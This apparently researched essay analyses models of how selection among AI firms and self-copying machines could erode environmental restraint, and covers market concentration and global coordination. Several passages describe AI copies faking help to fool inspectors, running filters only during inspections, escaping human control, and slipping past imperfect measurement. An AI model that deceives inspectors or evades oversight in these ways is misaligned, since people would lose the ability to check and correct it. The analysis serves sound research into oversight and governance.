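A firm that practises restraint only out of goodwill loses market share to one that doesn't, but people could make restraint worthwhile by rewarding it. The reward wouldn't have to be money. If machines sometimes broke down in ways that only people could fix, people could choose to help the firms that had shown restraint. Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT model this kind of exchange in the November 2026 draft of *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. They consider help to humans in general, such as public health services. Applying their results to air and water is our own interpretation.

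### Insurance against a breakdown

The model follows copies of AI systems through cycles of training and deployment that last between three months and a year. In each cycle, a copy either uses a fraction c of its resources to help humans or puts everything into making more copies. This c differs from the restraint cost in the earlier arithmetic, which is a fraction of a firm's growth rate. If unhelpful copies multiply by 1.5 in a cycle and c is 5 per cent, helpful copies multiply by 1.425, and their growth rate is about 13 per cent lower. This arithmetic is ours, as are the other worked numbers below unless we name a source.

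Copies in the same lineage run on the same software and infrastructure, so one fault can stop them all. In the model, this is called a shock and happens with probability p in each cycle. After a shock, a copy leaves successors only if humans or other machines restore it.

Suppose helping keeps humans healthy, and healthy engineers repair every broken AI system, whether or not it helped. All lineages then recover equally well, but only the helpful ones have sacrificed growth. After 100 cycles with two shocks, a lineage whose copies always help is less than 1 per cent as large as one whose copies never do. Better engineers wouldn't change this ratio, because their repairs would multiply both lineages equally. So in this model, a benefit that all lineages share can never favour helping.

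If humans repair only the copies that helped, a lineage that never helps dies out at its first shock. A lineage can also split its copies between helping and not helping. The table shows how such lineages fare over the same 100 cycles and two shocks, assuming each repaired copy leaves one successor.

| Copies that help | Cost in a normal cycle | Copies that survive a shock | Final size, with largest as 100 |
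|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 10% | 28 |
| 40% | 2% | 40% | 100 |
| 70% | 3.5% | 70% | 68 |
| 100% | 5% | 100% | 30 |

If a fraction f of the copies help, a shock multiplies the lineage by f, and a normal cycle multiplies it by an amount proportional to 1 − cf. The lineage's long-run growth is highest when f maximises

p·log f + (1 − p)·log(1 − cf)

which happens when f equals p/c, up to a maximum of 1. With p at 2 per cent and c at 5, that is 40 per cent.

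For the same reason, a lineage does best when its members split between two actions that the environment rewards only some of the time. In an example from *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), the lineage grows fastest with an 80 to 20 split, even though each copy then succeeds only 68 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent if it always took the more often rewarded action.

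No AI in the Lo and Zhao model has to care about people or understand the bargain. But the share of AIs that help doesn't depend on how much their help is worth to people. Filters that saved a million lives would spread no further than equally expensive filters that saved ten, if people rewarded both equally. Greater reliability can also work against people in this model. If better engineering made shocks four times rarer, the share of AIs that help would fall from 40 per cent to 10.

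### Imperfect checks and self-repair

Real inspectors make mistakes, and machines may learn to repair one another. Let s be targeting accuracy, the probability that humans restore a copy that helped. They restore a copy that didn't help with probability 1 − s, so an accuracy of 50 per cent means that they choose at random. Let r be 2s − 1, and let hA and hH be the restoration capacities of AI and humans, measured in successors per restored copy. If accuracy is above 50 per cent and humans offer no other reward, the share that grows fastest is

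helping share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r

with results below 0 counting as 0 and results above 1 as 1. The term p/c is the value of helping as insurance. The formula then subtracts something for repairs that humans give to unhelpful copies, and something more for repairs that AI carries out itself. With p at 2 per cent and c at 5, it gives these shares:

| Targeting accuracy | No self-repair | AI capacity 0.2 of human | AI capacity 0.3 of human |
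|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 20% | 11% |
| 90% | 28% | 3% | 0% |
| 80% | 7% | 0% | 0% |

Even if people target rewards perfectly, no copies help once AI can supply about 41 per cent of human capacity. Machines could therefore stop helping people well before they could manage without people. Even if machines can't repair themselves at all, targeting must be more than about 78 per cent accurate for any of them to help.

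For AI firms, a shock might be a fault in a shared model that shuts down every smelter that runs on it. Engineers could restart the smelters with working filters and leave the others off. Accuracy might be higher for filters than for most kinds of help, because an inspector can put a sensor in a chimney without knowing anything about an AI's motives.

Rewards between shocks can do more than repairs. Let B be such a reward, as a fraction of what a copy earns in a normal cycle. Lo and Zhao show that the fastest-growing lineage helps all the time if

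r × B ≥ c

A reward of 5 per cent of output is enough to sustain restraint under perfect targeting, rising to 6.25 per cent at 90 per cent accuracy. Neither rare shocks nor self-repair then matters. But the reward has to grow with the machine economy. In an economy 64 times as large as today's, 5 per cent of output would be more than three times what the whole world now produces. People could pay this out of their rents only if they owned a good part of that economy.

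### How dependence wears away

A lineage can reduce its dependence on humans by investing in its own repair robots. In the example with perfect targeting and no self-repair, it spends 2 per cent of its resources on helping people, because 40 per cent of its copies give up 5 per cent each. Once robots provide more recovery than helping people does for the same spending, the fastest-growing lineage spends 2 per cent on robots and nothing on people. In the model, this switch is sudden, and the two kinds of insurance never shrink or grow together.

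Growth alone can have a similar effect if a fixed number of engineers must serve more machines. Suppose AI can supply 0.05 of human capacity for each copy, and 35 per cent of copies help. After the AI population doubles three times, that ratio is 0.4 and fewer than 1 per cent help, even without any new invention. This applies when engineers have to visit each plant, but growth wouldn't dilute a software patch, because a patch can serve any number of copies.

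*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* reaches a similar conclusion about mutualism, a relationship that benefits both partners. It argues that humans lose their leverage as AI becomes more capable, and that mutualism then lasts only as long as someone reliably punishes misaligned variants. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) is more hopeful. In a simplified version of its model, stronger reciprocal ties raise the level at which both populations settle. But that result takes the strength of the ties as given, and Lo and Zhao argue that competition may weaken them.

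### Who does the checking

Someone has to check which firms deserve a repair. Lo and Zhao compare people who check with people who restore AI systems at random. If both groups benefit equally from the help that results, checking leaves people worse off than choosing at random, and selection eliminates those who check. If those who check also get some private benefit, checking can last, but only once enough people do it. In the example without self-repair, if everyone else chooses at random, no copies help unless more than 55 per cent of people check perfectly.

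Clean air is close to the worst case, because someone who never checks a chimney breathes the same air as someone who does. But natural selection among humans takes many generations, and people could stop checking much sooner because they are busy or see that their neighbours don't bother. Governments can also tax everyone to pay for inspectors, which would remove much of the difference in burden that drives this result.

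The inspectors would need skills that didn't depend on the AI they were inspecting. In another part of the model, people who keep such skills have fewer children in ordinary times but survive failures that people who rely on AI do not. If independence reduces births by 30 per cent and a failure strikes in 3 per cent of human generations, selection favours a population in which only a tenth of people stay independent. As AI becomes more reliable, failures become rarer, so fewer people keep the skills needed to control it.

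Stronger penalties don't necessarily solve the problem. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, humans reduce the growth of copies that they judge to be unhelpful, and they misjudge 10 per cent of copies. Helping takes 10 per cent of a copy's output, faking help well enough to fool inspectors takes 15 per cent, and escaping human control takes 20 per cent. Honest help grows fastest only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. If the penalty is smaller, copies grow faster by not helping and risking it. A larger penalty slows the growth of misjudged honest copies so much that faking help becomes the better choice. A firm might then run its filters only during inspections, much as Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that reduced their emissions during official tests.

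Better inspection helps more than harsher punishment here. If humans misjudged 5 per cent of copies instead of 10, honest help would win even at the maximum penalty, which stops a copy from reproducing at all.

### Help that isn't enough

Selection may preserve some help without preserving enough for humans to survive. In the model, helpful copies raise human population growth and unhelpful ones lower it, and both effects strengthen as AI becomes more numerous relative to people. If there is no limit to this, the share that must help is

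required share = harm / (good + harm)

where good is the benefit from each helpful copy and harm is the damage from each unhelpful one. If the two are equal, half of the copies must help. With the earlier values of p and c, perfect targeting and AI repair capacity at a hundredth of human capacity, only 39 per cent do. If AI can also outgrow the human population without human repairs, the human population eventually shrinks to nothing while more than a third of copies are still helping.

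Habitability is probably harder to preserve than this suggests. A smelter with a filter does less harm, but it doesn't remove the smoke from the smelter next door. If careful firms did nothing to offset the damage done by others, the required share of careful firms would be 100 per cent. A mixture would be safer if the careful firms also cleaned up after the others, for example by taking carbon dioxide out of the air.

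People are safest if machines can't repair themselves. When pollution kills engineers, the next shock disables more machines, so pollution falls and the human population can recover. Lo and Zhao prove that such machines can't drive the human population to zero if AI's effect on people has an upper limit. But the proof assumes that the harm ends when the machines stop, and a poisoned aquifer could stay poisoned for centuries.

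Luck can decide the outcome when AI can survive alone but human repairs still matter. The draft reports 1,000 simulations from the same starting point. In 52 per cent of them, helping reached the level people needed within ten human generations. In one successful run, AI suffered five shocks in the first human generation. In an unsuccessful run, it suffered only one shock, so it grew too fast for the human population to keep up.

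Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 random combinations of shock frequency, cost, accuracy and required share. Selection favoured enough help in only 2.4 per cent of them, even though Lo and Zhao assumed no self-repair. Adding a reward of 20 per cent between shocks raised this to 36.4 per cent. They chose the ranges for illustration and warn that the percentages are not probabilities of what will happen.

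Early restraint would not prove much either. In three simulated cases, an average of at least 87 per cent of copies helped during the first human generation after humans gave up control, but selection was pushing the share that helped towards 48, 38 and 20 per cent in the long run. If regulators saw nearly every firm still using filters after twenty years, they might wrongly conclude that regulation was no longer needed.

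The largest uncertainty is p. There is no record of shocks that destroy every unrestored copy of a lineage, so nobody can estimate how often they would happen. The formula also assumes that copies in a lineage act independently, but a firm might set one policy for all its plants. If it did, then with perfect targeting and the same p and c, the fastest-growing firm would use filters at every plant if AI repair capacity was below about 9% of human capacity, and at none if it was higher.

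### Machines that make too many machines

Firms earn money by making what people want, so a market might supply the right rewards without any inspectors. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) ask whether this works when machines build other machines. In their model, each machine's software determines how many new machines it makes before it starts making goods for people. The machine copies this software onto every machine it builds, and small copying errors supply the variation that Lewontin's conditions require. Humans own the firms and decide how much electricity each machine gets.

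In the efficient economy, each machine makes exactly one replacement for itself and uses the rest of its electricity to make consumer goods. If it can produce 1.5 units, people get half a unit. An error might create a machine that makes 1.05 replacements and 0.45 units of goods. If buyers can't tell the two types apart, they give both the same amount of electricity, and the new type grows by 5 per cent a round. If it started at one in a million, it would be as common as the original type after about 280 rounds.

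More machines then share a fixed supply of electricity. In the only stable outcome, each machine gets just enough to replace itself, and people have nothing to consume. No firm intends this, and the machines don't fight anyone for the electricity.

Transparency can prevent the collapse because it lets buyers pay different prices for different software. If greedy machines sell for nothing, a firm that runs one gives up consumer goods to make worthless copies. The firm therefore cuts the machine's electricity, and the type stops spreading. But if all types sold for the same price as consumer goods, firms would have no reason to give greedy machines less electricity, and those machines would still take over. So perfect transparency allows a stable, efficient economy but doesn't guarantee one.

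Surprisingly, almost perfect transparency isn't enough. Buyers in this version see how many machines a seller's machine made, plus a random error of at most a. Since a normal machine makes one, they can't rule out that a machine is normal unless the number they see is outside the range from 1 − a to 1 + a. Even if they destroy every copy from a machine that fails this check, a machine that makes h copies, with h slightly above 1, leaves an average of

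h × G(1 + a − h)

copies, where G(x) is the probability that the error is no larger than x.

Suppose errors follow a triangular distribution, in which larger errors are steadily less likely and those near the maximum of 0.1 are very rare. A machine that makes 5 per cent too many copies fails the check 12.5 per cent of the time, so its type shrinks by about 8 per cent a round. A machine that makes 1 per cent too many fails only 0.5 per cent of the time, so its type grows by about 0.5 per cent a round. If buyers measured ten times more accurately, the 1 per cent type would shrink too, but a type that made 0.01 per cent too many copies would still grow. Ely and Szentes prove that some small enough excess always spreads.

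Better measurement could still greatly slow the growth of greedy types. At 0.5 per cent a round, a greedy type needs about 2,800 rounds to grow a millionfold, or 230 years if a round takes a month. With the tenfold improvement, the fastest-growing greedy type would need about 23,000 years. The theorem identifies the stable outcome but doesn't estimate how long an economy would take to reach it.

The proof also requires errors to become gradually rarer as their size approaches the limit. If errors of every size up to 0.1 were equally likely, a machine that made 1 per cent too many copies would fail 5 per cent of the time, and the proof wouldn't apply. Buyers can't detect a 1 per cent excess from one measurement, but they could easily detect it by averaging 10,000 measurements from the same lineage.

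Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a blog post about an earlier draft, suggests other changes to the model. If costs rose with scale, greedy machines would find it harder to keep multiplying. They might also multiply at the expense of other machines instead of humans. And people could offer machines better contracts instead of only destroying bad machines. Better contracts could work for an AI that wants something, but the machines in the model only follow fixed code, so a contract would give them no reason to change.

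Other assumptions in the model favour humans. People can unplug any machine, and the machines can't hide what they are doing or respond to market prices. Nothing in the economy pollutes. To apply the result to habitability, we also have to suppose that a machine diverts resources from filters instead of from consumer goods.

That step suggests Lo and Zhao's accuracy threshold of 78 per cent may be too optimistic. Their copies either help or don't, so an inspector has only two cases to tell apart. Firms could instead run their filters at 99 per cent of the required strength, then 98, with each reduction too small for an inspector to notice. Inspectors could fairly easily enforce a rule that every smelter must have a filter, but a rule about how well the filter works would need continuous measurements, preferably from sensors the firm doesn't own.

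## Whether consolidation comes before selection has done its work

Selection against restraint needs many competitors and many rounds of growth or replacement, but an economy of AI firms might not keep thousands of competitors for long. If it consolidated into five giant firms, inspectors could watch them much more easily than five thousand small ones. If one firm or country wins nearly everything early on, selection stops, and air quality depends on the winner's goals.

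### Skill against restraint

The formula for the loss of restraint also describes how an economy becomes concentrated. Suppose ten AI firms start at the same size, and nine of them grow 10 per cent more slowly than the tenth because its software is better. After the leader has doubled in size n times, it is 2^(0.1n) times as large as each rival. It holds 21 per cent of the economy after 13 doublings and 70 per cent after 44, which is about as many doublings as the Sun's output allows. (This arithmetic is ours, as are the other worked numbers below unless we name a source.)

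A restraint cost of 1 per cent separates firms far more slowly than the gap in skill does. Over 44 doublings, it makes a careless firm 1.36 times as large as an otherwise identical careful one, while the gap in skill makes the leader 21 times as large as each rival. Skill therefore determines which firm wins, and it is largely luck whether that firm is careful.

Suppose that five of the ten firms are careful, and that growth rates also vary by luck, independently of restraint, on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the average. If restraint has no effect on growth, the fastest-growing firm is careful 50 per cent of the time. This falls to about 46 per cent if restraint cuts a firm's growth rate by 1 per cent, and to 14 per cent if it cuts the rate by 10 per cent.

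These figures assume that a firm with better software keeps its advantage. With permanent differences in skill, one careful firm outgrows one careless firm 47 per cent of the time when restraint costs 1 per cent. If both firms drew a new level of skill at every doubling, good and bad draws would partly cancel, while the cost of restraint would keep adding up. The careful firm would then be larger after 44 doublings only about 32 per cent of the time. Frequent changes of leader also slow consolidation, so selection has the most influence when no firm stays ahead for long.

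### Chance among a few firms

Chance matters in another way when there are few firms, because a single bankruptcy can remove a large part of the careful population. The statistician Patrick Moran published a simple model of this in 1958. Applied to firms, it keeps their number fixed at N. At each step one firm, picked at random, closes, and a copy of some firm takes its place. Careful firms are r times as likely to be copied as careless ones. If i firms are careful at the start, the chance that careful firms eventually take over the whole industry is

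(1 − 1/r^i)/(1 − 1/r^N)

With a 1 per cent disadvantage, r is 0.99. One careful firm among five then has a 19.6 per cent chance of taking over, compared with 20 per cent without the disadvantage. Among a thousand firms, the same disadvantage cuts its chance from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2.3 million.

| Firms | One careful firm, no disadvantage | One careful firm, 1% disadvantage | Half of firms careful, 1% disadvantage |
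|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9.6% | 49% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.6% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.00004% | 0.7% |

As a rule of thumb, luck mostly determines which type of firm takes over when the number of firms multiplied by the disadvantage is well below 1. In the industry of ten firms, half of them careful, one type takes over after about 65 closures on average.

Takeover need not be final, because newcomers can arrive with a different policy. If newcomers are rare and equally likely to be careful or careless, an industry of five firms is careless about 51 per cent of the time and careful about 49 per cent. An industry of a thousand firms is careless all but about 1/23,000 of the time.

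But the luck has to affect whole firms. If five firms own a thousand factories each, and accidents destroy one factory at a time, good and bad luck average out and the small disadvantage matters more. Moran's model better fits events that could ruin any of the five firms, such as a lawsuit, a failed product or a bad merger.

### How concentrated AI is now

The companies that own the most AI chips today are the most likely to build AI firms or rent machines to them. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, though its data don't cover every owner. The odds between these five companies and everyone else therefore shifted that far in less than two years. A restraint cost of 1 per cent would take about 52 doublings to shift the odds between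 two types of firm by as much.

Google owns about a quarter of all the computing power sold since 2022, more than any other owner, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. The companies that develop the most advanced models are more evenly matched. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five of them used in December 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

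| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

By a standard measure, these five are about as concentrated as 4.5 equal-sized firms would be. With so few firms, luck can matter, but there is no sign of a single winner. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent nearly all their chips, so a developer can move up the table without building a data centre, or drop down it if a supplier ends the lease.

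Economies of scale favour the largest AI companies. A model that costs $10 billion to train costs $100 per customer for a company with 100 million customers, but only $10 for a company with a billion. The larger company can charge less, or spend the difference on a better model.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A lead grows much faster if larger economies also have higher growth rates. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that this could happen once AI can do all work, because output could then buy more workers, who would produce more output. Forethought, a research organisation, illustrates the idea with a formula in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

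Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the starting size, t is time and k is a constant. If two economies begin at sizes 10 and 9, then by the time the larger has doubled ten times, it is about 115 times the size of the smaller. Under ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, it would still be 1.1 times as large.

Under this formula, a small reduction in growth from restraint also matters much more. If two firms start equal and restraint lowers k by 1 per cent for one of them, the careless firm is 11 times as large as the careful one after ten doublings, compared with 1.07 times under ordinary growth. But a careful firm still wins if it starts slightly more than 1 per cent larger than its rival. The firms' sizes when growth takes off could easily matter more than their environmental policies.

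Real economies wouldn't follow the formula exactly. Forethought points out that countries trade, so a country with a quarter of world output couldn't outgrow the rest if the other three-quarters formed a trading bloc. It would need more than half. The United States and its allies already have that much together, and a country that led in AI might reach it alone. Followers can also copy the leader's discoveries. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

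A single company would find it harder to outgrow the rest of the world. In Forethought's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in nine months. Forethought thinks this unlikely but "strikingly plausible". It first estimated that physical capital would double about once a year after AI matched humans, then added that faster doubling had become more plausible.

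Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, asks when an early lead fades and when it feeds on itself. In his model of two rival blocs, better technology leads to wider use, and wider use generates experience that improves the technology. When hardware is plentiful, a lead widens if

β × ρ > λₓ × λ_z

β is the rate at which wider use improves technology, and ρ is the rate at which better technology widens use. The two λs are the rates at which leads in technology and use change on their own, and are negative when the leads fade. If both leads fade by 20 per cent a year, the right-hand side is 0.04. The overall lead then grows if β and ρ are both 0.25, and shrinks if both are 0.15.

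In Sytsma's simulations, which varied the assumptions widely, about 20 to 24 per cent of runs tended back towards equality, while 39 to 62 per cent produced a hundredfold gap in income within 20 years. The rate at which a technology lead changes by itself was drawn evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five runs in eight assumed that a lead reinforces itself. Those runs produced 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps. The simulations are therefore better evidence about what could cause a runaway lead than about how likely one is.

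The larger problem for restraint is that the early race may favor careless competitors. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect explosive growth to reward countries without environmental protections, and more careful countries to lower their standards to keep up. They estimate that a $100,000 robot could pay for itself in under six months, and argue that a country that waived permits could soon have most of the world's industry.

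If robots and factories double every six months without environmental permits and every nine months with them, restraint slows growth by a third, not 1 per cent. After six and a half years, a country without permits would be about 20 times as large as one that requires them, if the two started level. Consolidation would not then come before selection, because the lack of restraint would be part of how the winner won.

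### What keeps competitors alive

Technology spreads through trade, partly because an AI company needs other people's factories. In Forethought's example, German workers use advice from American AI to build robots in German plants. Competition among American suppliers would lower the price of the advice, so German companies might keep most of the gains, and the new robots would be in Germany. The American government could ban such sales, but American companies would then lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese rivals.

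Open models, which anyone can download and run, spread the technology even further. A company that sells access to a closed model also lets rivals train models on its answers. This spread helps habitability by preventing a monopoly, but it also makes it easier to start a careless firm that undercuts everyone else.

Governments can keep competitors in business by blocking mergers or breaking up a monopoly, and they would have strong military reasons to stop a company from acquiring half the world's industry. Rival states might survive even when they can't compete economically. Assadi notes that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but much more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and artillery within range of Seoul. A country with 90 per cent of world industry might therefore share the atmosphere with several small, careless rivals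 that it didn't dare to attack.

Members of a winning coalition also have reason to fear one another. Forethought imagines a hundred people with equal wealth, of whom 51 trade only among themselves and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of those 51 could do the same to the other 25, and after seven rounds the coalition would be down to two people. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first round, although a shared ideology or a binding commitment could reassure them.

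Competition can continue inside a firm that has no competitors left, and it can bring back the free-rider problem. Suppose the firm divides its industry among a hundred equal divisions and gives each one new capital in proportion to its profits. A division that buys filters pays the whole cost but gets back only a hundredth of the saving, so it reports a lower profit than the other ninety-nine and receives less capital the next year.

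The head office can fix this more easily than a government could among independent firms, because it owns both the division that pollutes and the ones that suffer. It can pay for the filters itself or charge each division for its smoke. But it has to notice the problem, and if only humans suffer, it has no financial reason to fix it. It could also abolish the contest and allocate capital by plan, but it would then lose a convenient way to find out which managers, human or AI, are good.

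### Three ways to stop the competition

An "evolutionary future" that almost nobody would have chosen doesn't require any one competitor to win. Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent one.

A world government could forbid practices that give a competitive advantage but that people don't want. It might grow out of existing international bodies, most of which have little power to compel anyone, or out of conquest by a country that had outgrown the rest. It would also have to last, because if it broke up, even after a million years, competition could shape the much longer period that followed.

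Strong multilateral coordination could have the same effect without a central power. Assadi's examples include the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who in the 1970s divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the rules themselves. The international campaign against CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a closer precedent for keeping Earth habitable because it protected the atmosphere. AI firms might strengthen such an agreement by depositing money they would lose if they broke it, as Jon Hovi and others have proposed for climate treaties.

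Agreements still depend on honest measurement. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest in which entrants had to write inspection software for nuclear disarmament that looked sound but secretly gave false results. The winner's program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead. Software that two rival AI firms wrote together to check each other's chimneys could hide a similar trick. Assadi also doubts that advanced AI systems will cooperate easily by reading one another's code, since a neural network may be as opaque to another AI as a brain is to us.

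The remaining condition is a strong defensive advantage, which could protect a region's way of life but not its air. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean had this advantage until ships could reach them.

Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound. If an evolutionary future is certain when all of them fail, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

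Someone who puts these at 60, 70 and 80 per cent must accept a probability of at least 34 per cent. If they also see a 20 per cent chance that humans die out or lose control to AI before any of this happens, the figure falls to 27 per cent. To get the product below 1 per cent with three equal factors, a person has to think each condition at least 78 per cent likely to hold if those before it have failed. Assadi doesn't argue for particular numbers, but uses them to show that dismissing the possibility takes a lot of confidence about the distant future.

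The bound depends on the assumption that competition always produces something unwanted when nothing restrains it. It is also not a bound on the chance that the Earth becomes uninhabitable, since an evolutionary future might leave it habitable if restraint were cheap or industry moved into space. In the same example, leaving out the defensive advantage, which can't protect air, gives a 42 per cent chance that nobody can enforce a rule for the atmosphere.

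### What the winner wants

The conditions also have to be met in time. Assadi warns that competition may change what the competitors value, so that whoever finally gains the power to choose will choose differently from the people who existed before. In the earlier example of ten firms with different fixed policies, the average restraint cost, weighted by size, fell from 9 per cent to 2.3 per cent over 44 doublings. If those firms signed a treaty at the start, with votes in proportion to size, it would probably protect the Earth much better than one signed at the end. Hanson gives a separate reason to act early, arguing that rules for space must be set before the colonists scatter.

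AI could make late choices less dangerous because, as Assadi notes, a system whose goals have drifted may be resettable to an earlier version. But someone must have kept that version and want it back. A careless firm that had won the competition would have no obvious reason to restore the more careful AI it started with.

Bostrom thought only a singleton could control evolution, and a singleton's owner could pay for environmental restraint without falling behind competitors. If moving industry's heat into orbit took 3 per cent of output, the owner could pay that every year. But the owner could also choose to keep the 3 per cent. Customers who disliked that decision couldn't buy from anyone else, and governments the owner had outgrown couldn't easily overrule it.

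A bad decision could also last a very long time. Assadi cites Caplan's warning that a worldwide tyranny could stagnate without falling behind, because it would have no rivals to overtake it. Human regimes change when their leaders die and their supporters lose faith, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a regime run by AI could store one perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. The winner's policy could then outlast everyone who had a chance to object to it.
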